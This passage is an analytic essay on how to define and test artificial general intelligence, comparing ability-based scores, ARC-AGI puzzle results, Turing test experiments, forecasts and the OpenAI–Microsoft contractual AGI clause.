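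| Test case | Can do anything any human can do on a computer | Matches a well-educated adult in all ten abilities | Solves new kinds of problem at a level within the human range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Brilliant mathematical system with no long-term memory | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Machine with an ordinary adult's abilities | Fails | Probably fails | Passes |

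The middle column includes "probably" because Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a perfect score on their tests represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, which is more than a college degree requires.

Even a definition based on the median person gives odd results. Most people don't know the rules of chess, so a machine could match the median person without knowing them either. The commenter who explained the trouble with jagged abilities suggests comparing the machine with a median person after one month of training in the task. A single example was enough to find this change, which seems like a real improvement.

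### Exactness: whether people apply the definition alike

A definition may look exact to the person who wrote it while other people apply it in different ways. To test a definition of AGI for this, one can give several people the definition and the same descriptions of some AI systems, and ask them separately which systems are AGIs. The descriptions have to be detailed, or people may disagree about what the systems can do.

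The percentage of cases on which people agree is misleading, since some agreement is due to chance. The psychologist Jacob Cohen's *kappa* corrects for this. Let $p_o$ be the proportion of cases on which two people agree, and $p_e$ the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them says "AGI". Then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Suppose two people each judge 50 systems. They both say "AGI" for 10 and "not AGI" for 30, and they disagree about the other 10, five in each direction. They agree on 80 per cent, but each says "AGI" 30 per cent of the time, so by chance they would agree on $0.3^2+0.7^2=58$ per cent. Kappa is $(0.80-0.58)/(1-0.58)$, or about 0.52, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If two people agree on 98 per cent of systems only because both rarely say "AGI", their kappa is 0.

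Surveys of AI researchers show how much can depend on wording that looks exact. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked 352 researchers when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asked about the full automation of labour, which requires machines to be able to take over every occupation. Grace (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported the answers of 2,778 researchers who took a similar survey in 2023. In all three surveys from this period, the combined forecasts gave much later dates for occupations than for tasks:

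| Year of survey | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gaps are odd, since occupations consist of tasks. Perhaps respondents thought of translation and mathematics when they read "every task", and of nurses and judges when they read "every occupation". The choice between the two phrases changed the 2023 forecast by 69 years, while a year of unexpectedly fast progress between the last two surveys changed the forecast for tasks by only 13 years.

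The dates are now outdated, but the gap is still a good reason to test a definition in two wordings before a survey. If each half of a small group gets a different wording and the two halves give widely different answers, the definition isn't ready.

### Turning a definition into a score

Attaching measurements to a definition can make it more exact. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted psychologists' tests for the ten abilities in their definition and gave each ability a weight of 10 per cent. A score of 100 per cent means AGI. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that they left out six physical or sensory abilities in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, such as smell and touch.

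| Ability (10 points each) | An example of what it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Knowing what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Algebra, probability and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
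| Working memory | Updating a list of digits | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a story after a delay | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Noticing what is missing from a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeating a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reacting to a sound | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

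Hendrycks and colleagues' website gives scores only for these two models. Anyone can score a newer system, because the framework describes tasks and leaves the grading to its users. Different graders may therefore give the same system different scores, so it would be useful to know their kappa, which measures how much they agree beyond chance.

Hendrycks and colleagues admit that the equal weights are a choice. If the first three abilities counted double, GPT-5 would score 66 per cent instead of 57.

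Adding up the scores is also a choice, and it can decide the verdict. Suppose a machine scores 100 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth. The arithmetic mean, which adds the scores and divides by ten, is 90. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root, is

$$\sqrt[10]{100^9\times 0}=0.$$

With a pass mark of 80, the machine is an AGI by one average and scores zero by the other. Hendrycks and colleagues give almost the same example, a machine that scores 90 per cent overall but zero for long-term memory storage. Such a machine would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the ten separate scores alongside the total.

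Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires at least adequate ability in every area, so that strength in one can't make up for serious weakness in another. Fourati uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent $p$. For $n$ scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$,

$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

When $p=1$ this is the arithmetic mean. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and lower values of $p$ penalise weak areas even more. Fourati's coherence-based score is the average of $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from $-1$ to $1$. By this measure GPT-4 falls from 27 per cent to 7, and GPT-5 from 58 to 24. (Fourati's starting figure for GPT-5 is one point higher than the published total.)

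It helps to compare the lopsided machine with an even one that scores 50 on everything:

| Way of combining the scores | Nine scores of 100 and one of 0 | Ten scores of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 90 | 50 |
| Fourati's coherence-based score | About 38 | 50 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 50 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 50 |

The lopsided machine is ahead by the arithmetic mean and behind by the other three measures. Which result is right depends on what people want the machine for. An employer who needs help with mathematics would prefer the lopsided machine, while someone who wants an assistant to learn a job over several months might have no use for it.

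Fourati's measure has a technical weakness because it depends on the number used in place of zero scores. A single zero would reduce averages such as the geometric mean to zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of full marks. That is why GPT-5's geometric mean is 16 per cent although it scores zero for long-term memory storage. If the replacement were a thousand times larger, the geometric mean would roughly double even though GPT-5's abilities had not changed, because $1000^{1/10}$ is about 2.

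Fourati also notes that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles, are closer to its 24 per cent on the measure than to 58 per cent. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 per cent on the puzzles. This is weak evidence for the measure, because the percentages are on different scales and a point on one need not equal a point on the other.

All these averages are equal when every score is 100, so someone using Hendrycks and colleagues' strict definition can decide whether a system is an AGI without choosing between them. They need to choose one before reporting how close the system is to AGI or setting a lower pass mark.

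### Whether the test measures the right thing

A test can give the same result every time and still measure the wrong thing. This is a danger when researchers use human tests on machines. Repeating a list of digits backwards is a reasonable test of a person's working memory, but a simple program can do it with a list of any length. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that a century of research on people has made such tests reproducible, but has not established that they measure the same ability in a machine.

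Hendrycks and colleagues call a related problem "capability contortions". A system that can keep a very long text in its working memory may seem to have learned a company's entire codebase, but it retains none of it after the session ends. They don't count this as long-term memory, and they expect the workaround to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. Someone who defines AGI purely by performance might disagree, because they would have no reason to care how the workaround succeeded at those tasks if it did.

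Chollet designed his tests around a different danger. A developer can make a system good at almost any known task by giving it enough training data or building in enough knowledge, so skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence. His definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills takes this into account. Without most of its formal apparatus, the idea is that for a given level of skill at a task,

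$$\text{efficiency}\ \propto\ \frac{\text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{built-in knowledge}+\text{experience}}.$$

Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 20 hands and the other after 2 million. They are equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the first is much more intelligent.

His ARC-AGI puzzles are meant to test this. In the original version, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising the answers to old puzzles shouldn't help much.

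The puzzles are supposed to be easy for people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report by the organisation that runs the tests, states that two people scored 97 and 98 per cent on the original private set. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. This shows that people can solve the puzzles without special training, but not that an ordinary person would solve nearly all of them, because a puzzle that eight out of ten people failed could still have qualified.

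ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with interactive environments. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it tests exploring, building a model of the environment, setting goals, and planning and carrying out actions. Models improved very quickly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that two leading models scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent earlier in 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with an adapter for OpenAI's models.

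The two set-ups differ mainly in what the model can remember. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard one lets a model carry forward notes it selects, while the adapter also preserves its reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points higher than its score on the standard set-up at maximum effort. The 99.9 per cent run was also cheaper, at $18,817 compared with about $26,000.

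It isn't obvious which score is the right one. People who play the games remember their own thoughts, so the adapter makes comparing models with people fairer in one way. The standard set-up is the same for every company's models, so it is better for comparing models with each other. TNW admits that its earlier coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the adapter to an older model's 7.8 per cent without it.

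The choice of set-up also affects the ranking. ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026 lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra needed the adapter for its perfect score. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported that month that Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79. A definition that required 75 per cent on the standard set-up would include Fable and exclude Astra, although Astra scores higher with the adapter.

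Do these results show that AGI exists, if we accept Chollet's definition of intelligence? AGI Society reports that ARC Prize has cautioned against treating saturation of ARC-AGI-3, meaning scores close to the maximum, as proof of AGI. There are good reasons for this caution:

- The environments are only a small sample of the things a system might have to learn. Astra had not been tested on several other abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence.
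- People can build systems specifically for the tests. In the competition that ARC Prize runs alongside its tests of commercial models, the best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026, according to Faisal. ARC Prize calls such competition entries "purpose-built", and nobody has to think that a purpose-built puzzle solver is an AGI.
- Chollet's definition counts all of a system's built-in knowledge and experience. Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of the levels, which is impressive evidence of efficiency *within* the games. It doesn't take into account the enormous amount of material that Astra had learned from before it started playing.

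The scores are still evidence, because they refute the prediction that models of this kind would never master unfamiliar environments and because a low score would have counted against Astra under Chollet's definition.

### Fruitfulness and simplicity

Carnap measured a concept's fruitfulness by how many general statements people can make with it. This measure is hard to apply literally because anyone can produce endless trivial variations of one statement. A more practical test is to ask what else we could expect of a system if we knew only that it met the definition. If the definition were based on $100 billion in profits, we could infer very little about what the system can do.

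The concept of general intelligence is useful when applied to people because their mental abilities are correlated. Psychologists call the common factor behind people's test scores *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) remarks that psychology therefore already has a definition of general intelligence, and that AI researchers have mostly debated the concept without referring to that definition. Someone who knows a person's scores for nine abilities can make a decent guess at the tenth. This method fails badly for GPT-5, which averages 63 out of 100 on the nine abilities other than long-term memory storage but scores 0 on storage.

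Machines may have a different kind of common factor. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies which found that many AI abilities correlate closely with the computing power used in training. A model that is better than its predecessor at one thing therefore tends to be better at others, even if every model has the same gaps. If that pattern holds, a definition of AGI can support useful predictions about which models are better, but it doesn't justify assuming that a machine with most human abilities has the rest.

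Simplicity matters mainly when two definitions do equally well on the other requirements. The OpenAI charter's definition fits on one line, which is an advantage in conversation, but people have to settle several questions before they can apply it. Hendrycks and colleagues take many pages to describe their tests because they settled more of those questions in advance. A short definition with a detailed appendix may be the best compromise.

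### Examining who sets the definition

Carnap didn't ask who was proposing the new concept or what they stood to gain from it. The DAF-AGI framework, which J. E. Aguilera Briones presented in June 2026 in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, adds this question to a version of Carnap's requirements. It is for people who need a public verdict on whether AGI has arrived, for example because a regulation depends on it. A user rates a definition low, partial or high on five criteria:

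1. **Testability.** Could competent people agree on whether a system has passed?
2. **Generality.** Does the definition require breadth, in a way that nobody can adjust after seeing a system's results?
3. **Autonomy.** Does it state whether a system has to set its own goals? Either answer is acceptable, but silence is not.
4. **Comparison.** Does it specify the standard, such as the median adult or an expert?
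5. **Stability.** Will the same rule still mean the same thing later, so that old results remain comparable?

The framework doesn't add up the ratings, because a total would hide the disagreements the framework is supposed to reveal. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies that a system has passed, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may change the rules. Aguilera Briones doesn't treat a financial interest as proof that a definition is wrong. A safety standard written by the company it regulates might be excellent, but people would be right to want someone else to check it.

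Aguilera Briones applied the criteria to one example from each of five families of definition. The table's last column shows the verdict on the common claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many mental tasks.

| Type of definition | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Does the claim pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforming people at mental tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | It can, if people accept the chosen tasks |
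| Doing economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided |
| Reaching a level on a scale (Google DeepMind) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No |
| Matching human abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Acquiring skills efficiently (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |

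The claim could pass only under the performance-based definition, which has the lowest ratings. That definition is easy to satisfy because the person making the claim can choose the tasks. The claim also gains some credibility from the phrase "well-educated adult". For Hendrycks and colleagues, matching such a person requires all ten abilities, while the claim requires only good performance on "many" tasks.

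A supporter of the claim could object that the stricter definitions use the wrong standard. If a system can do most of what an educated adult is paid to do, they might say, it shouldn't matter whether it also solves puzzles. Aguilera Briones accepts this as a legitimate argument for *choosing* a performance-based or economic definition. The people making it should then argue openly about which definition to choose and disclose what they would gain.

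Some of the verdicts are already out of date because they rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025. The verdict under Chollet's definition relied partly on the 24 per cent score in the 2025 ARC competition. With scores above 90 per cent, someone would have to judge that case again, probably relying on the reasons why even a perfect score isn't proof. The other verdicts also need new evidence, such as a test of whether recent models can store long-term memories.

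The ratings also depend on what the definition is for. A forecaster might accept a less stable definition if it tracked a measurable trend. A regulator who wanted an early warning might prefer one that sometimes gave false alarms. Aguilera Briones expects the same procedure to work for these purposes, but with different ratings.

The main limitation is that Aguilera Briones designed the framework, chose the definitions and did all the scoring. A second way of grouping the definitions gave a similar result, but Aguilera Briones devised that grouping too, and discloses a professional interest in the framework's adoption. Nobody has yet shown that other people would give the same ratings. This would be fairly easy to test, since there are only 25 ratings and the paper includes the scoring rules. Until someone does, the ratings are one careful reader's opinion and are probably less useful than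 the framework's questions.

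## Applying, revising or dropping a definition once AI systems reach it

In MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), Muehlhauser proposed four operational definitions of AGI: passing a strict Turing test, making coffee in an unfamiliar house, earning a university degree, and doing people's jobs. He thought each was probably harder than the one before. No machine was close to meeting any of them at the time, so he can't have chosen them to favour or exclude a particular system. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the definitions are a fair test of how much it helps to write a definition down early.

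### The strict Turing test

Muehlhauser took his version from the Loebner Prize, a yearly competition for chatbots. To win the top prize of $100,000, a program would probably have had to convince half the judges that it was human in an unrestricted 30-minute conversation, and to interpret sound and images as well as text. The organisers planned to settle the exact conditions after a program had won a lesser prize of $25,000. No program ever won either prize, and the competition had closed by 2020.

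The best substitutes are experiments that use text alone. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had interrogators exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time and then say which was the person. Jones and Bergen told the models to act like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of five-minute games, and GPT-5 in 59 per cent of fifteen-minute games. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23 and 17 per cent respectively.

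Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, because there is less Finnish text to train on and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. They registered this prediction before the experiment, and it failed. Of 36 judges, 17 correctly identified the human, 16 chose ChatGPT 5.2, and 3 were too unsure to count either way. The sample is so small that judges who could spot the model 60 per cent of the time might easily have produced the same result. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but a typical judge asked only five questions.

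Machines have done badly in other versions of the test. Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, followed Turing's instructions more closely with an older model, and only one participant mistook it for a person. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, tested nine systems that converse in speech. Listeners judged them human 7 to 31 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for real people speaking English and 70 per cent for those speaking Chinese. The systems mostly understood what people said, but their intonation and emotional expression revealed that they were machines. The study's data end in September 2025, so newer systems may do better.

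None of these experiments combined half an hour of conversation with sound and images, so none meets Muehlhauser's first definition. Together they establish that a model can pass for a person in a text conversation, but very few people concluded from this that AGI had arrived.

### Coffee, a degree and a job

The coffee test began with Wozniak's 2007 prediction that no robot would ever make coffee in a house it had never entered. Goertzel and colleagues turned this into a possible definition of AGI in 2012. The robot has to enter an average American home, identify the coffee machine, work out what the buttons do and find the coffee in the cupboard.

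AGI Society lists the areas in which people have evaluated GPT-6 Astra: reasoning, computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. None of these requires a robot to search a stranger's kitchen. The coffee criterion also doesn't specify how many kitchens the robot must succeed in. A robot that completes each of four independent steps 90 per cent of the time would make coffee in about 66 per cent of houses, and people could disagree about whether that is a pass.

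Even a clear success might not impress everyone, because many definitions of AGI now exclude physical tasks, which people once assumed would count. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* cites Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight.

Goertzel also proposed the third definition, which requires a robot to enrol at a human university, take classes as other students do, and get its degree. According to AGI Society, Astra scored 57.2 per cent, using tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic subjects, and 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Few undergraduates face questions that hard, so Astra could probably pass many university exams. But a degree also involves seminars, laboratory work and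 building on what one learned two years earlier, and exam scores are weak evidence of ability in those. Muehlhauser thought the degree was probably harder than making coffee, but his order reflected what people find hard. For current systems, the academic part of the degree looks easier than making coffee.

Muehlhauser preferred the fourth definition, Nilsson's employment test, which requires AI programs to be able to perform the jobs that people ordinarily do. Nilsson then specified that the programs need only the *potential* to completely automate economically important jobs, since many jobs will disappear for other reasons, as buggy-whip making did. Muehlhauser suggested listing jobs and giving machines the vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a commercial driver's licence. He admitted that this was a little unfair, because probably no single person could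 pass them all.

There is more evidence about this test than about the coffee or the degree, and current systems don't meet it:

- Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.
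- Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, tested models on chip design, law, finance and other valuable kinds of work, and the best model scored 12 per cent. They wanted a very hard benchmark and deliberately left out several industries, so this doesn't mean that AI can do 12 per cent of the economy's work.
- Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) describes a shop in San Francisco that an AI system ran by itself. It fell behind with the rent, approved staff leave too readily, and lost $62,000 in its first four months.

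Huxiu also reports that GPT-6 Astra can work independently for about 12 hours if it has to succeed half the time, but for only 70 minutes if it has to succeed 80 per cent of the time. So whether a system "can do" a job depends heavily on how reliable it has to be, which Nilsson didn't specify. A result on GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of professional work, would be obvious evidence on whether Astra meets the OpenAI charter's definition, but EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI published none.

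The employment test hasn't ended the argument about AGI either, but its results are useful to people who don't care about the word. An employer can use them to find out which work a model does badly.

### Comparing Astra with everyone's tests

A week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, with Brockman's and Huang's claims in the news, AGI Society compared the model with the tests that researchers had proposed for AGI. It concluded that there is no generally accepted empirical test. It had no Astra results for some of the proposed tests. For Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test, a test of whether a machine can originate something its designers can't explain from its design, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Astra's scores on newer benchmarks were very uneven. It scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a system operates a computer, but 41.4 per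 cent on AutomationBench, which is closer to ordinary office work.

The comparison includes the ten tasks that Marcus and Brundage bet on at the end of 2024, which range from turning written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check to writing Pulitzer-worthy books. On the day of Astra's release, Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive but expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. *On Progress Toward AGI*, a discussion on a physics forum, quotes him as adding that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. That may already be out of date, since Astra's work on checking the Navier–Stokes proof is at least relevant to the task about proofs.

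Even if succeeding at eight of the ten tasks is strong evidence of AGI, succeeding at fewer needn't be strong evidence against it, since hardly any human could do one of the tasks, writing a Pulitzer-worthy book.

Huxiu argues that disagreement over whether AGI has arrived shows that it hasn't, because people would stop disagreeing if it had. This would be a good argument if everyone meant the same thing by "AGI", but they don't, so some people could keep disagreeing whatever machines became able to do.

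### When it is fair to change a definition

Chess is the classic example of a test that people abandoned after a machine passed it. When Newell and his colleagues put such weight on chess in 1958, they cautioned that some trick, as different from human thinking as a wheel is from a leg, might play excellent chess without helping anyone understand human thought. They saw no sign of one. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion largely by searching some 200 million positions a second, which was very much the sort of trick they had in mind. People who then stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence had a good reason, which Newell and his colleagues had given almost forty years earlier.

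Probability theory helps to separate good reasons from excuses. Let $A$ mean that a system has the ability a test is supposed to detect. By Bayes' theorem, a pass changes the odds of $A$ as follows:

$$\frac{P(A\mid\text{pass})}{P(\neg A\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid A)}{P(\text{pass}\mid\neg A)}.$$

Suppose we start with even odds that a system has the ability, and think that systems with it pass the test 90 per cent of the time and systems without it pass 10 per cent of the time. A pass should then make us 90 per cent confident that the system has the ability. If we discover that systems without the ability pass 60 per cent of the time, the same pass should make us only 60 per cent confident.

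Revising a test is legitimate if we have evidence for that second figure besides our dislike of the result. For chess, the evidence was that Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess. We have similar evidence about the Turing test. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, GPT-4o without instructions to play a character did no better than ELIZA, at 21 per cent against 23, although it is vastly more capable. The instructions raised GPT-4.5's rate from 36 per cent to 73, but being told to use slang doesn't make a model more intelligent. Interrogators asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of the games. Jones and Bergen reply that a machine can't win on superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than half of the real people it competes with. They still suggest that the test measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence, and Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem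 More Human Than Real Humans* that seeing how machines pass "forces us to rethink what it measures".

A critic might say that mastering unfamiliar games would show general intelligence, then ask for a Nobel Prize instead once a machine masters them. If the critic can't explain what was wrong with the games, all they have learned about the test is that a machine passed it. One could ask whether they would also have dropped the test if the machine had failed. Enthusiasts can make the same mistake in the other direction, by replacing a demanding definition with an easier one when they want to announce a success.

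Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus signed Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, but he answered Huang with the ten tasks, several of which look to Forrester more like superintelligence than AGI. Marcus didn't invent the tasks to keep Astra out, since he agreed on them with Brundage in 2024, before the definition appeared and long before Astra. Forrester still has a point, because a person with two published standards can always appeal to whichever one gives the answer they want, unless they say beforehand which one decides.

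It helps to state the purpose of a definition along with the criterion. Suppose a group of economists writes, "We will call a system an AGI if it can do 90 per cent of the tasks on this list. We want to know when demand for office workers will collapse." If a system passes and employers go on hiring as many office workers as before, the economists can say that the list left something out without denying that the system passed. If they had published only the list, a critic couldn't tell whether they later changed it to serve its purpose better or to avoid admitting that a system had passed.

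ARC Prize says openly that its benchmarks must advance as AI does. It keeps the old scores and has never promised that a perfect score would mean AGI, so its new versions aren't evasive. But if a benchmark gets harder whenever somebody passes it, it can measure progress without ever showing that AGI has arrived. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* instead proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which the judge can design any task and doesn't reveal it in advance, so developers can't train a system for it. However, two judges may set tasks of very different difficulty.

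### Two bars from the same company

Two founders of Google DeepMind now offer very different standards. Legg, who suggested the name "AGI", uses "Minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of mental task that people typically can. He gives it a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, a figure he called provisional, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Demis Hassabis reserves "AGI" for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that he expects one within two to three years, and that he has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

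Legg compares a machine with ordinary people, and Hassabis compares it with one of the greatest scientists who ever lived. A system could easily meet Legg's standard and fail Hassabis's. A system built for physics might meet only Hassabis's, if it could derive general relativity but not plan a holiday.

Legg's bar has the familiar problem that someone has to decide what people can "typically" do. Hassabis's test sounds as if it would have a much clearer outcome, but it would be hard to run. Today's models were all trained on text that covers relativity, so researchers would have to train a new one on far less text. If it failed, they wouldn't know whether it lacked intelligence or just enough training text. They would also have to be careful with hints, since suggesting curved geometry would reveal much of the answer.

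Legg's and Hassabis's forecasts are only a year or two apart, so a reader who sees both might assume they predict the same event, though they use different standards. It helps that both men published their standards before any system had clearly met either one. Someone who adopts Hassabis's standard today can dismiss a claim that Minimal AGI has arrived as irrelevant, but someone who adopts Legg's today and switches to Hassabis's when a machine meets Legg's would need to explain the change.

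### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For almost seven years, a great deal of money depended on a definition of AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the software developer Willison (2026), begins in July 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. The only public definition, in OpenAI's charter, described AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Until October 2025, OpenAI's board alone could declare that AGI had arrived (TechRepublic, *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*).

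In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a more concrete definition the year before. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems with the ability to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, which came to about $100 billion. This threshold is a poor account of general intelligence, but it suited a contract because it kept Microsoft from losing the technology before it could repay Microsoft's investment. Even so, the companies might have disagreed about whether a system was able to earn money that it hadn't yet earned.

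OpenAI (2025) announced new terms with Microsoft that October. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft would then lose its exclusive rights and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, and OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with it. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had one to resist, which is a good argument for an outside panel. The companies also limited how much depended on the declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 whether or not AGI arrived, and would lose the research rights after 2030 at the latest. But OpenAI didn't say in the announcement who would sit on the panel or what definition they would apply. In February 2026 the companies said only that the contractual definition was unchanged.

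On 27 April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI replaced the AGI condition with dates. Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes from this phrase that the AGI clause is no longer in force.

| Version | What would decide | What it fixed | What it left open |
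|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The charter's definition, as OpenAI's board applied it | Who decides | What "most economically valuable work" includes |
| Agreement reported in 2024 | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | A number | How to judge profits that nobody has made yet |
| October 2025 | A declaration by OpenAI, which a panel verifies | Who checks the declaration | Publicly, the panel's members and its definition |
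| April 2026 | The calendar | When payments and rights end | Whether AGI exists |

The last version is the only one that both companies can apply without arguing about AI. However, the clause was meant to tie the terms to what AI can do, and this version no longer does that.

The change also affected the consequences for OpenAI of saying that AGI is here. Huxiu reports that when Brockman welcomed journalists to the AGI era on 3 September, one of them asked whether this was a formal announcement. Brockman answered that AGI was no longer tied to the agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a mission-level, even spiritual, concept. Seven months earlier, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel. Brockman may have been sincere, but people usually choose their words more carefully when a contract depends on them.

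### A forecasting question with detailed rules

Forecasters can't replace the condition with a date, because the date is what they want to predict. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a question by Matthew Barnett asks when an AI will first pass a long, informed and adversarial Turing test. Barnett offered it as a clearer definition of AGI than an earlier question on the site. The main conditions are:

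- The AI communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours.
- All the judges, and all the people competing with the AI, have an expert understanding of current AI and the ways it fails.
- The judges try in good faith to unmask the AI, and the people try to show that they are human.
- At least half of the judges rate the AI as more human than at least 20 per cent of the people.

The question resolves on the day someone publishes a credible report of such a test. None of the experiments described above would resolve it, because Jones and Bergen's longest games lasted 15 minutes, the Finnish games lasted less than two hours, and neither study required expert judges.

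These rules are much more precise than the question "when will AGI arrive?", but they still leave room for dispute. One problem is that the rules allow researchers to make the test easier by inviting more people to take part. If the AI competes with one person, at least half of the judges have to find it the more human of the two, as in Jones and Bergen's test. If it competes with five people, half the judges only have to find it more human than one of them. The AI could then pass even if the other half all correctly named it as the machine, which is three times the one-in-six rate expected from random guessing.

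Metaculus's administrators decide whether a test was well designed, and forecasters can allow for this because they know it in advance. The date they are forecasting also depends on when somebody organises a two-hour test with experts, which might be long after an AI could have passed. Given what Jones and Bergen found, a forecast on this question is better evidence about when machines will seem human than about when they will be generally intelligent.

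### Dropping the word

If every definition leads to this much trouble, people might do better to drop the term. Toner thinks "AGI" was useful only while AI was far from meeting any of its definitions. In her view, people now use it mainly to say that AI will cause some drastic change or that it can still get much better.

For the first purpose she recommends naming the milestone and what it would lead to:

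- Fully automated AI research could cause an intelligence explosion.
- AI as adaptable as people could cause massive and permanent job losses.
- Self-sufficient AI would no longer need people to supply its energy and chips, so it could dispense with them.
- Conscious AI, or AI that deserves moral consideration for some other reason, should change how people treat it.

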